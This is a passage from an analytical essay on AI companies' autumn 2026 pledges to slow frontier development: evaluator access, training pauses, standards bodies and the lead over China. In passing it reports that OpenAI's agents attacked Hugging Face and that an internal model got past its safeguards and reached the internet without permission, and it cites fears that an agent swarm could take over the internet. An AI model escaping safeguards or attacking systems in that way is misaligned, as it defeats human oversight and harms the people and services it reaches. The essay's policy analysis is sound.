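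If every developer followed only this rule, two equally capable developers would never pause. Equal capability would then prevent restraint, which is the opposite of what the parity thesis claims. The rule makes more sense in Gan's model, where a lab that is far ahead loses little by slowing down.

### What did the companies promise in September?

The signatories of the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* came from competing companies and included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They did not commit their employers to anything, so no company could break the statement's terms. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

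In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He gave two reasons for acting now: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

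Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei called it "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", but without a limit on pace, an evaluator has nothing to check a company's pace against.

Three rivals replied within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Only Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators.

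They also seemed to mean different things by pacing. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A company could follow Musk's version and still race internally. To check whether a company was following Altman's version, rivals would need to know how fast it would otherwise have chosen to go, which they can't observe.

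The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been privately discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in mid-September that the company had been working with the other two for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Altman reportedly told employees that the industry would have to create the body without relying on the American government to lead (Business Today).

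A standards body could define a breach, which none of the September statements did. By 30 November the companies still seemed far from a definition. That day Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI described as a starting point for shared standards. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold.

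OpenAI suggested that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, might be used to set the thresholds. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains a model gets from reasoning step by step. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its systems became much more capable. Webtekno adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's own figures because the company measured its models on internal code. It also says that Altman and Brockman proposed no way to enforce the limits.

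The nearest thing to a joint agreement is the voluntary accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. They promised to use independent outside auditors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported that two months later there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

### What can the evaluators see?

Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without permission. In October, METR was the only evaluator at the highest level, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR's staff have Anthropic laptops and office space, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk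 to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

Critics doubt that the evaluators are independent. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the company. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

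These ties matter more to rivals than they might to the public. The public wants to know whether a company is dangerous, and a partly independent evaluator can still tell them something useful. A rival that is holding back must trust the evaluator enough to keep holding back to its own disadvantage.

A company that has made two promises can keep the weaker one and claim to have kept its word, as OpenAI's agreements with four assessors show. OpenAI signed them on 16 November and presented them as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge of employee-level access.

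Anthropic's access has limits too. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company that wanted to get around them. He says Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses.

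### Did anyone slow down?

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported stopping some of their work during the autumn:

| Company | What it said it stopped | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | Unclear whether it had ended by December |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
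| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | When Anthropic is better at flagging misuse |
| Anthropic, November | Using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable | 14 days after training |

OpenAI paused after an internal model got past its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company said the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Anthropic said no incident had prompted its training delay. It said the delay would give it time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Neither company made its pause depend on what the other did.

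Anthropic also used some of the time from its delay to strengthen its security, so it relies less on its rivals to follow the norm against theft. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, and has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security, with over 100 more to follow (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026)).

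Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a large model. Amodei considers six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its rivals did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead. The actual loss should be less than that, because Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research.

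Outsiders have little way to check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

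The law offers some protection against a false claim. In the prospectus for its public share sale in November, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. Investors could sue, but a rival that had slowed down because it trusted Anthropic might have no remedy.

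The 14-day wait is probably too short to slow development much yet. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it delays when each new model can help build the next. If every model needed the previous one's help, a 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six. Safety research is exempt, so a company could evade the rule by describing capabilities research as safety work.

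Meanwhile, companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), from the partisan website Freedom Bunker. None of these releases broke a promise, because Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay without committing Google to a speed, and Anthropic did not announce its hold on new releases until the end of November.

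Releases are also weak evidence of whether developers slowed their research. A model released in November may have finished its main training months earlier, so a slowdown in training that began in September might not show in releases until well into 2027. By then, a rival that had not slowed down would have a head start of several months.

### The lead over China

In the September essay, Amodei accepts that there is a limit to how far American companies can slow down. He argues that if they gave up more than their whole lead over China, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. He puts that lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that.

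A pacing agreement among American companies could therefore have a last period, when their lead over Chinese developers was nearly gone. Companies that expected the agreement to fail then might abandon it earlier. This is less likely because nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, so the companies can't agree on when it will run out. It is also less likely if Chinese developers depend on American progress, as ChinaTalk suggests, because they would then slow down to some extent too.

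An agreement that included China would remove the problem. According to the Los Angeles Times, Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for AI that improves itself would be harder still. A broad slowdown or pause would be the hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country with a deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage.

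The governments have not gone even as far as the easiest of these. After Trump hosted Xi in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei (2026) reviewed progress with China at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and mentioned only the hotline and efforts to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack and retaliating, but it doesn't limit how fast either side develops AI.

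Neither government welcomed a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. A Chinese developer that shared this view would see an American offer to slow down together as a way to keep it behind, and might reject the offer even if the American developer intended to keep its side of the deal.

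### Cooperation or self-interest?

Some of what happened looks like the start of conditional cooperation. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators within hours, and OpenAI and Anthropic both later reported restraint that required some sacrifice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

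These rewards come from third parties, so, like side payments, they can sustain a practice even when no rival would punish a breach. Amodei thinks they are strongest for the company in the lead, which helps if the leader is also the most tempted to race. But the leader has to keep advancing to stay ahead, and Mowshowitz objects that this draws competitors into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices.

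A developer that cares mainly about safety might also act as Anthropic has. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that sees an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly itself, and a 60 per cent chance if a rival does. Stopping alone would make things worse. Suppose the company also sees a 90 per cent chance if everybody slows down. It would then want a joint slowdown and have no temptation to cheat, so it would need reliable information about its rivals more than a way to threaten them.

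That conclusion depends on how much the company trusts itself. Another commenter guesses that Amodei puts the risk of doom below 1 per cent if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. A developer that believed this about itself would rather win the race than join a slowdown with a 90 per cent chance of success, and would be tempted to defect for what it considered everyone's good. Rivals equally confident in themselves would feel the same temptation. The commenter expects Anthropic to keep its word unless superintelligence is only months away, when the temptation would be greatest.

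Sceptics think large companies are asking for rules that suit them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, says the requirements Amodei wants would impose fixed costs that big developers can absorb and small ones can't. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they didn't, their appeals would look like a bid for regulatory capture. *The American Conservative* predicts an AI cartel that benefits incumbents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is making AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. He opposes letting the industry regulate itself.

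Sacks' complaint about costs has some merit, though Ya Libnan notes that small models can be dangerous too, especially when users can download and modify them. The dare had mixed results. OpenAI paused after a security failure, while Anthropic voluntarily delayed a training run but decided for itself how long to wait.

The two readings are compatible, since a company that profited from a joint slowdown would be more likely to keep to it. The danger is that a company could get much of this benefit without slowing down. Rules that kept out small competitors would help Anthropic even if it raced OpenAI and Google as hard as ever.

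We can better tell the readings apart by looking at how companies respond when a rival falls short. If their cooperation were conditional, they would penalize a rival's breach. The clearest case so far is OpenAI's failure to give its assessors the access Altman had promised. Two weeks later, Anthropic was still working with its own evaluators and announced further restrictions on itself. That was probably good for safety, but it gave OpenAI no reason to do better.

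Amodei, who heads the company most often described as the leader, doesn't seem to expect rivals to discipline one another. He wrote in his November essay that the only way to ensure universal compliance is "to mandate it in law", and he suggested giving the government power to block training runs and releases.
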